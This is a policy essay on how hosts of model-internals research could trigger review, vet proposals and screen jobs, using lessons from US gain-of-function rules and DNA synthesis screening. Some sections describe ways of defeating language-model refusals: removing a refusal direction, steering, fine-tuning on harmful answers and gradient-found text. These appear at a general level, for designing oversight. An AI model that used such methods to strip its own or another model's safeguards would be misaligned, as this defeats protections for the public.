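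This definition covers much more than its predecessors did, including work on mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which Epstein had warned the 2024 policy would miss. The new policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even software for designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate matters. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, projects already identified as potential cases stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

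### Four proposals in seven years

Of these triggers, the 2017 test has the clearest record. HHS reviewed four proposals under it between December 2017 and 2024. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes what happened to them.

| Year referred | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes |
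| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, no part funded |

NIH had already funded the first two proposals before the 2014 pause, which diverted their money to other research. So only two new proposals reached the reviewers in seven years. Epstein reports that the low total surprised people who had helped write the policy.

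A survey suggests there was much more to review. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, sent questions to 1,096 biosafety contacts, mostly in the United States, and about half replied. They asked whether the respondent's workplace conducted research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 people who answered this question, 63 said yes, 254 said no and 44 didn't know.

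Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein thinks the answers still represent many tens of institutions. Epstein offers two explanations for the mismatch and finds neither very reassuring. The respondents may not have known the official definition and assumed it was far broader than it is. Or they may have understood it, and the vast majority of the research it describes never reached HHS.

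The first explanation probably accounts for more of the gap. The official test required a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and few experiments are likely to produce one. The survey's wording, "may generate", was also looser than the official "reasonably anticipated", and its question wasn't limited to HHS-funded research. Confusion was common at the later workshop, although one participant there thought the 2017 definition was clearer than the one that followed.

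But the second explanation is hard to rule out, because HHS saw only what the funding agency referred to it. In the survey, about 4 per cent of respondents at institutions with a single biosafety specialist reported this kind of research, against 32 per cent at institutions with five or more. This may be because institutions with riskier research have bigger teams, or because people with more time to look find more, but the survey can't show which.

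After seven years, nobody outside could tell whether the trigger was suitably selective or barely working, which should worry a provider. A provider could avoid this uncertainty by counting the projects its trigger flags and having a second person apply the trigger to a sample of the rest.

### Whether anyone can anticipate a result

The American policies from 2012 to 2024 use the phrase "reasonably anticipated," and some researchers think this standard is impossible to meet, because they wouldn't need to do an experiment if they knew what it would produce. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent harm has to judge an experiment beforehand, since it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether anyone should have started it. Judging beforehand requires anticipating the results, so the rule can only ask that this be done reasonably.

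Epstein is right that somebody has to make a forecast, but the reply leaves open whose forecast counts and how likely the bad result has to be. Godbold and colleagues note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the lack of a standard for this. They also show that people can disagree sharply about whether a result was foreseeable, even after it has happened. The scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus called the result "a complete surprise", while a later analysis argued that it was fully predictable from the evidence available at the time.

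The 2024 policy addressed both questions. Officials were to consider what people with relevant expertise would generally expect, and to count outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" but not those that were possible but highly unlikely. The mousepox team's surprise would therefore not have decided whether its experiment needed review, since the standard was what experts in general would expect. But "non-trivial" is vague. One expert could take it to mean 1 chance in 100 and another 1 in 5, and they would send very different numbers of projects to review.

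The objection is weaker for model internals. Many of the worrying experiments are meant to produce the worrying result. Someone who removes a refusal direction, for example, expects the model to refuse less. When the result is uncertain, the host can run the job, keep the altered model, and count how many harmful requests it answers before anything leaves the host's servers. By contrast, a biologist who makes a virus to find out whether it is dangerous already has the virus. The host's measurement comes too late, though, if the user can read the altered model's answers while the job runs.

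### Proposals for a DURC rule for AI

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposed extending the dual use research of concern (DURC) approach to language models by rewriting the seven biological effects for AI. For example, weakened immunity became the failure of watermarks and fact-checking tools to keep up with machine-written text, and a wider range of hosts became the wider range of people who could afford to misuse a model. The paper concluded that research on generative AI, and on language models in particular, should count as DURC.

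They wanted the research to continue and recommended standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers, better training data, hidden watermarks in generated text and rules for sharing responsibility among developers and users. They also warned against controls so strict that they make a model's language bland. Most of these are duties for developers, but a host could adopt several. The scheme fails as a trigger for review, however, because every project on a language model would meet it, and the linguist would need the same review as the person removing refusals.

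The second of the seven effects, making a vaccine ineffective, has a closer counterpart in model internals than the one already proposed for it. Refusal training resembles a vaccine because it is added to prevent a known harm, and an experiment that removes it resembles one that defeats the vaccine. Read this way, the second effect would cover only a small set of experiments.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that DURC can hinder open science and that strict rules are hardest on researchers who are not yet established. Earlier official guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard they could hardly apply in practice. DURC's reliance on government research funding matters less here, because a host can refuse access no matter who funds the experiment.

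*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) comes closer to what a host needs. It proposes sorting biological data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The vast majority of data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The highest level covers data that can reasonably be expected to teach a model how variants of pandemic-capable viruses become more dangerous than the natural strains. Each restricted level describes the feared ability in general terms, then gives examples of data that might provide it.

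Bloomfield and colleagues treat those examples as hypotheses. They assume that a model will learn more from laboratory measurements of what a virus does than from the virus's genetic sequence alone, though they concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. They want researchers to test how much each type of data contributes and officials to turn the results into classifications that are easy to apply. If a type of data turns out to be harmless, officials can remove it from the list without rewriting the rule.

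### A trigger for model internals, drafted two ways

A host could write its rule for which experiments need review in either of the two styles the US government has tried. Both drafts here apply only to models that outsiders can't already get with the safeguards removed, because reviewing experiments on other models would prevent little harm.

The first lists techniques. A project needs review if it will:

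1. strengthen, weaken or remove a direction in the model's activations;
2. ablate any other part of the model; or
3. fine-tune the model on examples that answer harmful requests.

The second names an outcome. A project needs review if people with relevant expertise would see at least a 1 in 20 chance that it will produce an altered model, a file or a new method that:

1. gets the model to answer at least 10 percentage points more of a fixed set of harmful requests; and
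2. people outside the project could obtain and use with little further work.

The second condition is a version of "directly misapplied". The two figures are arbitrary, and a provider might choose others, but with figures, two reviewers can discover that they disagree. The host can also measure the 10 points, which nobody could do with "significant negative societal consequences".

Suppose five teams apply to the same host to use a large open-weight model. Few people can afford to run the model, and no altered copy of it is in circulation.

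| Project | Technique version | Outcome version |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists strengthen a direction linked to formal writing | Review | No review |
| A team retrains the model to rate job applications without regard to sex | No review | Unclear |
| A team looks for the directions that control refusal | Review | Depends on what leaves the host |
| A team attacks a new defence against tampering | Review for some attacks | Review if it will publish a new attack |
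| A team asks for a copy of a model whose refusals it has already removed | No review | Review |

The linguists' project raises the *E. coli* problem again. Steering is one of the main reasons to want full hosted access, so a rule that lists techniques would send reviewers many studies of grammar, tone and French. The host could limit the first item on the list to directions that affect refusal, but then someone would have to know what a direction does before deciding whether the rule applied, which would make the list a test of outcomes.

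The bias study looks just as innocent, and the technique version doesn't cover it because none of its training examples is harmful. Yet even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Widening the third item to all fine-tuning would cover the study, but also every customer of a service such as Tinker. The outcome version doesn't give a clear answer either, because experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 20. Of the five cases, this is the one that resembles the mousepox experiment, since a team with a good purpose may get a bad result it wasn't looking for. The host's best course is to test the model on its fixed set of harmful requests before and after the retraining. If the second score is 10 points higher, the retrained model should not leave the host without a review.

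Both versions can catch the search for a refusal direction, and they should, because the result may be a small file that anyone with the same model could use to disable refusals. Under the outcome version, the team can avoid review by asking only for refusal rates and leaving the direction on the host's servers. Nothing usable would then get out, and a paper describing the method would add little to what researchers published in 2024. The technique version would require review whether or not the team took these precautions.

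Experiments that test a defence are harder to handle. The technique version covers attacks that steer or ablate the model, but not attacks that use odd strings of text or techniques not yet invented. The outcome version covers any new attack that the team plans to publish. The odds of success are well above 1 in 20, given how quickly outside teams have broken earlier defences. But the attack may defeat only a defence that no released model uses yet, in which case review delays useful work for no gain.

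For defence research, a short review that covers only which models an attack works on would be better than an exemption. An attack that also works on models already in use would be just as dangerous if it came from a defence study. The 2017 policy exempted vaccine research, and the NSABB later recommended ending that exemption because a pathogen is no safer for having come from a vaccine project.

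The request for a copy is the most dangerous of the five, but the technique version does not cover it, because copying a file is not steering, ablation or fine-tuning. The host could add copying to the list, as HHS added H7N9, but only after noticing the gap, and the new item would also cover people who wanted to take home a model retrained for translation. The outcome version covers the request without amendment. The altered model already exists, so the host can measure how often it complies, and after the transfer the model will be outside the host's control.

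The outcome version is the better rule for these cases. Its main weakness is that it depends on applicants' descriptions of their projects. A user who described the removal of refusals as a study of grammar might pass review, and the host would find out only by measuring the altered model. The technique version is stronger here because software can detect from the submitted job that a direction is being removed, whatever the user calls it.

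So a provider could adopt the outcome version as its rule and keep the techniques as a list of prompts, each with a worked example of a project that needed review and one that didn't. Bloomfield and colleagues chose a similar structure. The examples would also meet a repeated request at the Gillum and colleagues workshop for real cases that participants could show to scientists.

A host can also test its draft rule before imposing it on researchers. Two people could separately apply the draft to 50 past projects from the host's records. If they disagreed about 2 of the 50, the wording would probably be clear enough, but if they disagreed about 15, the host would need clearer definitions or more examples.

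## Reviewing proposals before the work begins

Once a project triggers review, the reviewer could be the researcher, the researcher's employer, the provider or an outside board. The review could happen when the project is only an idea, just before access begins, or when a paper is ready to publish. Biologists have tried most of these arrangements, but their most famous attempt came at the publication stage, when review is least useful.

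### The H5N1 papers

No one with a duty to consider misuse looked at the ferret experiments until late 2011, when officials asked the NSABB for advice. By then, the experiments were over and the two papers were already with *Science* and *Nature*.

The board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. It first recommended that the journals publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after the authors had revised both papers, it reversed that recommendation. According to Epstein, the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. Scientists outside the board were also split.

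The board had few good options by then, although its reversal looks bad. The viruses existed and the researchers knew how they had made them, so only the wording of two articles was left to control. If someone had consulted the board two or three years earlier, it could have looked for a safer way to answer the same scientific question.

A provider would be in the same position if it first learned of a project from a paper on disabling its model's safeguards, when the researcher already had the altered model on a laptop. It can avoid this more easily than a biology funder can, because the experiments can't run without its machines. It can approve a plan, then review the work again before any files leave those machines.

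### Approvals that missed the risk

Early review doesn't help much if the reviewers ask the wrong question, or if each body assumes that the project is another's business.

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to exist in nature. The team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, and an American drug company, Tonix, paid for the work. Critics worried that others could bring back smallpox in the same way. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, sent the paper to its committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then the virus had existed for more than a year. American policy at the time would not have required an earlier review, because the money was private, the laboratory was Canadian and horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents.

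The Boston University case of October 2022 had more reviewers, but still nobody had settled beforehand whether the federal test for pandemic research applied. Researchers there posted a paper on a hybrid of two coronavirus variants that killed 80 per cent of the mice infected with it. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's research had not heard about this experiment, and one of its officials said the institute would have wanted to discuss it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to report it. The hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original 2020 strain, so the university may have been right about the danger.

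Reviewers and overseers can also disagree about what a committee approved. In 2022 an NIH scientist told *Science* about a plan to combine a milder strain of mpox with a deadlier one. In 2024 a congressional committee's investigators reported that an NIH biosafety committee had approved the experiment in 2015, and accused the agency of misleading them about it for more than a year. The government maintained that the experiment was never done. Without a clear public record of the approval, outsiders had to take one side's word.

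Two of these cases involve biosafety committees. Universities set them up mainly to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory, and a committee can do that well without considering how an outsider might use the results. The public also could not easily check the committees' work. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that new NIH rules would require the committees to publish the minutes of future meetings, and that requirement took effect in June 2025. A draft policy that NIH (2026) summarised in August would also require institutions to keep a current list of committee members on their websites.

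A provider could make the same mistake by accepting an approval letter from a university ethics committee. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny Roses*, a paper on the misuse of language technology, that such committees mostly consider harm to study participants. An experiment that removes a model's refusals may have no human participants, so the committee could approve it without discussing the risk that concerns the provider.

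### Who should do the reviewing

The people who understand an experiment best usually have the most to gain from it.

| Reviewer | What they know best | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The experiment | Wants to do it |
| Employer | The researcher's record and facilities | Wants grants and publications |
| Provider | The model and attempts to misuse it | Wants customers; may dislike awkward findings |
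| Outside board | How similar projects were decided | Few, unless members compete with applicants |

Leaving everything to the researcher takes little effort, but the evidence for it is poor. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology in the spring of 2022. About 77 per cent of the 48 who finished the survey considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the largest group, 31.8 per cent, said they took no steps. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is small, and another 208 people started the survey without finishing it. It also predates ChatGPT, so researchers may be more alert now. Still, people who finish a long survey about misuse are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues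 are.

Scientists on a review board have a different weakness. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) argued in *Biosecurity Policy in the US* that scientists can judge a project's benefits, how much damage misuse would do, and perhaps how hard misuse would be, but not how likely misuse is. Scientists don't know which groups want to misuse the work, what those groups can do, or how well the authorities are stopping them. Intelligence agencies know more but are reluctant to share it. Lev and Samimian-Darash therefore expected boards to pass some dangerous projects and hold up some harmless ones.

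A large AI company is better placed than a biology board to compare a proposed attack with real misuse, because it runs a chat service and can see what people try to do with it, including which safeguards they attack and what they ask for once they get past them. It could tell its reviewers whether the proposal resembles anything in the previous month's traffic. A university host such as NDIF sees far less of this activity and would have to ask the companies for help.

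But the company has commercial reasons both to approve proposals and to refuse them. A business that sells fine-tuning will not want to lose a customer over a doubtful project, while the developer of a closed model may not want an outsider to show how easily its safeguards fail. If the developer refused a proposal on safety grounds, outsiders could not tell whether it feared an attacker or bad publicity. Many providers also employ people who study model internals, and they would be reading rivals' unpublished ideas.

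For ordinary projects, the provider's staff should probably review proposals, since they know the model and can respond quickly. They should promise confidentiality and not review proposals that overlap with their own research. Applicants should be able to appeal a refusal to someone the provider doesn't employ. If the provider intends to refuse a project that tests the provider's safeguards, it should send the proposal to that person first.

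### The American system of 2026

The U.S. government's policy of July 2026 uses all the reviewers in the table except the provider, which has no real equivalent in biology. A project that might be dangerous passes through them in this order:

1. The scientist leading the project decides whether it meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing.
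2. An official at the scientist's institution certifies that the application is accurate.
3. If the project may meet either definition, the scientist and an institutional body of at least five life-science experts prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits.
4. The funding agency checks the attestation. If it wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, it asks the scientist and the institutional body for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
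5. A single independent board for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
6. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institutional body checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

Members of the institutional body must not have a conflict of interest with the research they review, but they can work for the institution that would receive the grant. They and the scientist together write the assessment that serves as the board's main evidence. Involving the scientist is sensible because no one else knows the project as well, but the scientist also has the most to gain. The policy partly offsets the scientist's influence by letting security and intelligence agencies contribute information to the board, which is roughly what Lev and Samimian-Darash wanted.

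The 90 days begin when the board receives the papers, so the target excludes the time needed to write them. The board is supposed to finish urgent cases within 30 days. A wait of either length would seriously delay research on model internals, where a whole project may take less than three months.

A scientist who notices that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a change, or who deliberately sign a false attestation, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Institutions that neglect their duties face the same penalties. The government can also check a sample of the attestations in which scientists reported no danger.

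Scientists may flag even remotely doubtful projects for fear of a five-year ban, or they may persuade themselves that a doubtful project is fine because they fear months of review. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger. The ban would end many academic careers, so it should at least make people read the form carefully.

A provider can't threaten most of its users with anything comparable. It can close an account and tell the person's employer, which would worry a doctoral student but not someone who had signed up under a false name. Written attestations are therefore worth more from researchers whose identity and employer the provider has checked. From anyone else, an attestation mainly gives the provider a clear reason to close the account if the jobs don't match what the user promised.

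The new system would have handled the Boston experiment better, because institutions that receive federal money must now assess all their life-science research, whoever funds it. But they have to report potentially dangerous work funded from non-federal sources only once a year, so the federal government might still learn of such an experiment after it was done. The system would still not cover a privately funded Canadian project such as horsepox.

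As far as public documents show, the system is not yet working. The board was due to be set up by October 18 and agencies' guidance was due by November 17, while institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own bodies. By early December, neither the guidance nor the names of board members seemed to be public. The pause on projects already flagged was still in force in September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed an earlier deadline for issuing the policy itself.

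### What reviewers should ask

HHS's 2013 rule for bird flu research set seven conditions for projects, and later policies kept most of them. Several apply fairly easily to research on model internals. Reviewers had to find that the question mattered to public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that the laboratory could manage the risks.

The condition about less risky methods is the most useful for a host. A team that wants to know how refusal works could often begin with a small open-weight model, because an altered copy would add almost nothing to what people can already download. The team would then need the closed model only to check whether its findings carried over. Reviewers could approve the first stage immediately and consider the second when the team had findings to check.

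Reviewers can also approve work on the condition that it stops if a result passes a set limit. NIH told the coronavirus researchers it funded in Wuhan to stop and report back if any hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one. This was a good idea because nobody had to predict the result, but its weakness was that NIH depended on the researchers to report it. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, the organisation holding the grant, had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

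A host could set a similar limit and measure it without asking the researcher, using the before-and-after test suggested for the study of job applications. Reviewers could approve such a project at once, and most teams would never reach the limit or have to wait while a committee guessed whether they might.

All this depends on applicants giving specific answers. At a 2018 workshop described in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018), the chair, Sue Meek, warned against "box-checking" exercises in which nobody thinks about what the boxes mean. Applicants can easily answer no to "Could this work be misused?", but "Which files will you take away, and who will be able to get them?" is harder to answer without thinking. A reviewer can also compare the second answer with what the team later downloads.

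### The credible-threat rule

The first of the 2013 conditions allowed scientists to create an enhanced virus only if the same virus could evolve naturally, no matter how careful the scientists were. By 2017, the condition instead required the pathogen to be a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic", since a future pandemic might not have a natural origin.

Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a pathogen would never appear outside the laboratory, a vaccine against it protects nobody. The research becomes the only likely way for the pathogen to hurt anyone, through an accident or theft.

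The 2024 policy dropped the condition, which Epstein finds hard to explain. Benefits still had to justify risks, but without the condition a researcher could argue that fundamental knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify almost any risk. The 2026 policy doesn't restore the condition.

An AI version might limit research to attacks that real adversaries could mount, but this rule gives odd results when applied to actual projects.

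| Project | Could attackers discover it themselves? | Could they use it once published? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating refusal in a model anyone can download | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Steering a closed model past its refusals | No | Not without similar access | Forbidden |
| Using a closed model's gradients to find text that defeats its refusals | No | Yes, through the chat service | Unclear |

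The rule handles the first project well. Attackers can already do this, so defenders should understand it, and the research adds little danger.

It gets the second one wrong. An escaped virus can spread on its own, but a steering attack on a closed model does nothing unless someone with access to the internals applies it. The study would carry little risk as long as the altered model stayed with the host, and it could show whether refusal is as fragile in the strongest closed models as in the older open ones. An attack that outsiders can't use today may also become usable if somebody steals the weights.

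The third project is the closest match to the pathogens that worried Epstein, because it would give attackers something useful that they would have struggled to find. A ban still seems too strong, because the developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter before the paper appears, whereas nobody can quickly make a whole population immune to a new virus. But if the text also works on open-weight models, the copies that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable. Reviewers should let such a project go ahead on condition that the developer sees the results first and the team tests which other models are affected.

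So the credible-threat rule would be a bad reason for a host to refuse a project, but the application form should include the two questions in the table. If attackers could use a result that they probably wouldn't have discovered on their own, reviewers should focus mostly on how the team will publish it.

Epstein wants researchers to prove that benefits exceed risks only when their work could endanger whole societies. Fundamental research in general is exempt from this standard because its benefits often appear years later and nobody can predict them. Very few experiments on model internals come close to that level of danger, and a linguist who can't name a practical use for a study of formal writing shouldn't have to invent one.

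### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Proposal review has also been used in AI, although for a broader purpose. In 2020, Stanford University began requiring applicants for certain AI grants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they received any money. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) defends this timing by arguing that checks at publication come after researchers have chosen their models, data and evaluation methods.

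Applicants write a statement about who their project might harm and what they will do about it. A panel drawn from several disciplines replies with questions, points out risks the applicants have missed and may ask for stronger precautions. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or tells the funder that the benefits don't seem to outweigh the risks. By November 2024, the process had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with funding totaling $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute.

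Researchers seemed to like the review. In a survey after the first year, everyone who replied was willing to go through it again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These figures are encouraging, but the people who ran the review also ran the survey, and applicants for future grants have a reason to answer favourably. Nobody measured whether the review prevented harm.

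In one case, a team wanted to build a program that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publish guidance on proper use and to monitor users. The panel thought this was too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious people and urged the team to do more. The team then consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the panel for help. The researchers would probably have settled for weak precautions if nobody had read their answers, even though they had spotted the danger themselves.

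A provider shouldn't copy Stanford's whole scheme. The process identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of projects at the AI institute. That may fairly describe AI research, but a provider that fully reviewed every such project would soon run out of reviewers. Stanford aimed to improve each project a little, and it could reasonably raise remote possibilities because the usual result was advice.

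Stanford also had more leverage. The average proposal was worth about $420,000, and people will fill in a long form and answer a panel's questions for that much money. They are less likely to do so for a free account on a research service when they could rent a machine and run an open-weight model themselves. No host of model internals seems to have published a comparable record of reviewing proposals. NDIF may require a brief statement of intended use, but this is much closer to a sign-up question than to Stanford's review.

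### How many reviewers a host would need

The Stanford figures come to roughly 30 to 40 proposals a year. A popular host could receive far more, and the published accounts of these reviews don't record how many hours each review took. The estimate below therefore rests on assumptions that a host could replace with its own figures.

Suppose every team fills in a one-page form, which one staff member reads in 20 minutes. One project in ten meets the trigger and goes to two reviewers, who each spend three hours on it. One in a hundred is difficult enough to go to an outside panel of five, who each spend four hours on it.

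| Hours a year | 50 projects | 500 projects | 5,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading forms | 17 | 167 | 1,667 |
| Full reviews | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Outside panel | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **57** | **567** | **5,667** |
| Full-time staff needed, at 1,600 hours each | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

With 50 projects, someone on the existing staff could do most of this in a week or two. With 500, it would be a regular part of somebody's job and would bunch up before conference deadlines. With 5,000, the host would need a small department, and the outside panel would be hard to staff. If the same five people heard all 50 difficult cases, each would spend 200 hours a year on them, or about five working weeks, which few academics would do unpaid.

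The trigger for full review affects these totals more than anything the reviewers do. A rule that listed steering and ablation could easily send half of all projects to full review instead of a tenth. Full reviews at the largest host would then take 15,000 hours instead of 3,000. The host would need 11 full-time reviewers, and most of them would be reviewing projects about grammar and tone.

At $100 an hour, the original version would cost about $57,000 a year for 500 projects and $567,000 for 5,000. By the illustrative figures in the section on preventing harm, even the smaller sum is more than ten times what screening would save for a small open-weight model. For a large open-weight model, screening would save an estimated $500,000, which easily covers the review of 500 projects but not 5,000. For a closed model, the estimate is $5 million, well above the cost in both cases. A busy host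 with several kinds of model would do better to ask for proposals only from teams that want to change the internals of a closed model, or to take away an altered copy of a model that few others can run.

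## Screening each request automatically

If a host asks only a few teams for proposals, no one will have read a plan for most jobs, so software will have to check them. The closest precedent is custom DNA synthesis, where suppliers take orders from strangers and try to pick out the few orders that could help someone make a weapon.

### The two checks on a DNA order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, built a working poliovirus from commercially available pieces of DNA, without starting from a live virus. One of them described the study as a warning about terrorists.

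Suppliers responded with two checks. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces their history in detail. In the sequence check, software compares the order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the customer check, the supplier confirms who is ordering and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the person's job. The customer check is necessary because, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, the risk depends on who wants the DNA and why, which the sequence alone can't show.

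The suppliers themselves do both checks. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules require a human expert to look at every match with a dangerous sequence. The expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to more questions about the customer, or rejects it.

In 2009, two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed replacing expert review with software that compared orders with a prepared list, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies had dropped the idea by September of that year. Their worry about cost was still reasonable. The price of DNA kept falling while experts' time did not get cheaper, so screening took up a growing share of the cost of an order. This problem is worse for a host of model internals, because a job may run in under a second and a person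 needs perhaps 20 minutes to understand it.

DNA customers also worry about confidentiality, since an order can reveal what a company is working on. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. A host can't easily do the same, because it has to read a job to run it, but it can at least limit which staff see the jobs its software flags.

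### What US policy requires after November 2026

For most of this history, American suppliers screened voluntarily. A 2024 federal framework would have required publicly funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared that they screened, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025. A year later, Epstein and colleagues were still hearing from researchers who didn't know which rules applied to them.

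The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening.) Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. To be certified, a supplier has to:

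- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders; and
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the software and the suppliers by simulating attacks. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

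The rule for benchtop machines is the closest parallel in biology to what a host would do. A new machine must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The check therefore happens inside the equipment, just before the job runs.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further complaints from biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science* that the policy applies only in the United States, that it exempts the many machines already in use, and that NIST may not receive enough money to do its part. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027. Before the policy appeared, *Competitive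 Compliance* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, cited an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend DNA synthesis screening beyond federal grantees. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in June calling for screening to be required by law.

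### How the checks did when people tested them

The best-known test took place in 2024, when Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), placed disguised orders for DNA from which someone could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. According to Epstein and colleagues, 36 of the 38 companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

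The IGSC called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and it said its members had carried out both checks correctly. This is a fair defense of the customer check, since the customers were legitimate scientists. It is less reassuring about the sequence check, and the test can't show whether suppliers would have filled the same order from a stranger. A host that tests its own screening should therefore send the same job from a well-known university account and from an unknown one. If only the unknown account gets stopped, the software is mostly checking reputations.

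A second group, with researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and makers of screening tools, tested the software by itself. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, then ran the results through four tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that not all of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned versions. The toolmakers then wrote patches, and by October 2025 the patched software flagged 97 per cent of the malicious orders.

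*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test by the same group, which gave the four patched tools material from 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. For the shortest sequences that the 2024 framework planned to cover, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or make this software, so they had reasons to want a good result, but they also published the bad scores.

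A screening tool can produce many false alarms when it is used for something it wasn't designed to do. Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, describe a study of BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences that many suppliers have used for screening. On average, about 34 per cent of its results wrongly indicated a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

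All these tools check whether a sequence resembles one already on a list. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that they should predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles, and suggests starting with toxins as the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues agree that such tools are needed but say that none is ready for use. They expect that judging very short or heavily altered sequences reliably will also require context, such as the customer's other orders.

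### What a host can see in a job

A DNA supplier sees a sequence and a customer, and has to guess the rest. A host has more to go on, because the experiment happens on its own machines. It can observe:

- the operations, meaning which internal values the user wants to read, overwrite or remove;
- the prompts that the user gives the model;
- the outputs, including text that the model writes after the change; and
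- the data leaving, meaning whatever the user takes away.

NNsight sends the operations and the list of values to save together as one graph, so software can read all of it before the job starts. The software can also trace how the job computes each returned value, so it can distinguish a single percentage produced by a long calculation from a raw list of activations, even if the user gives them the same name.

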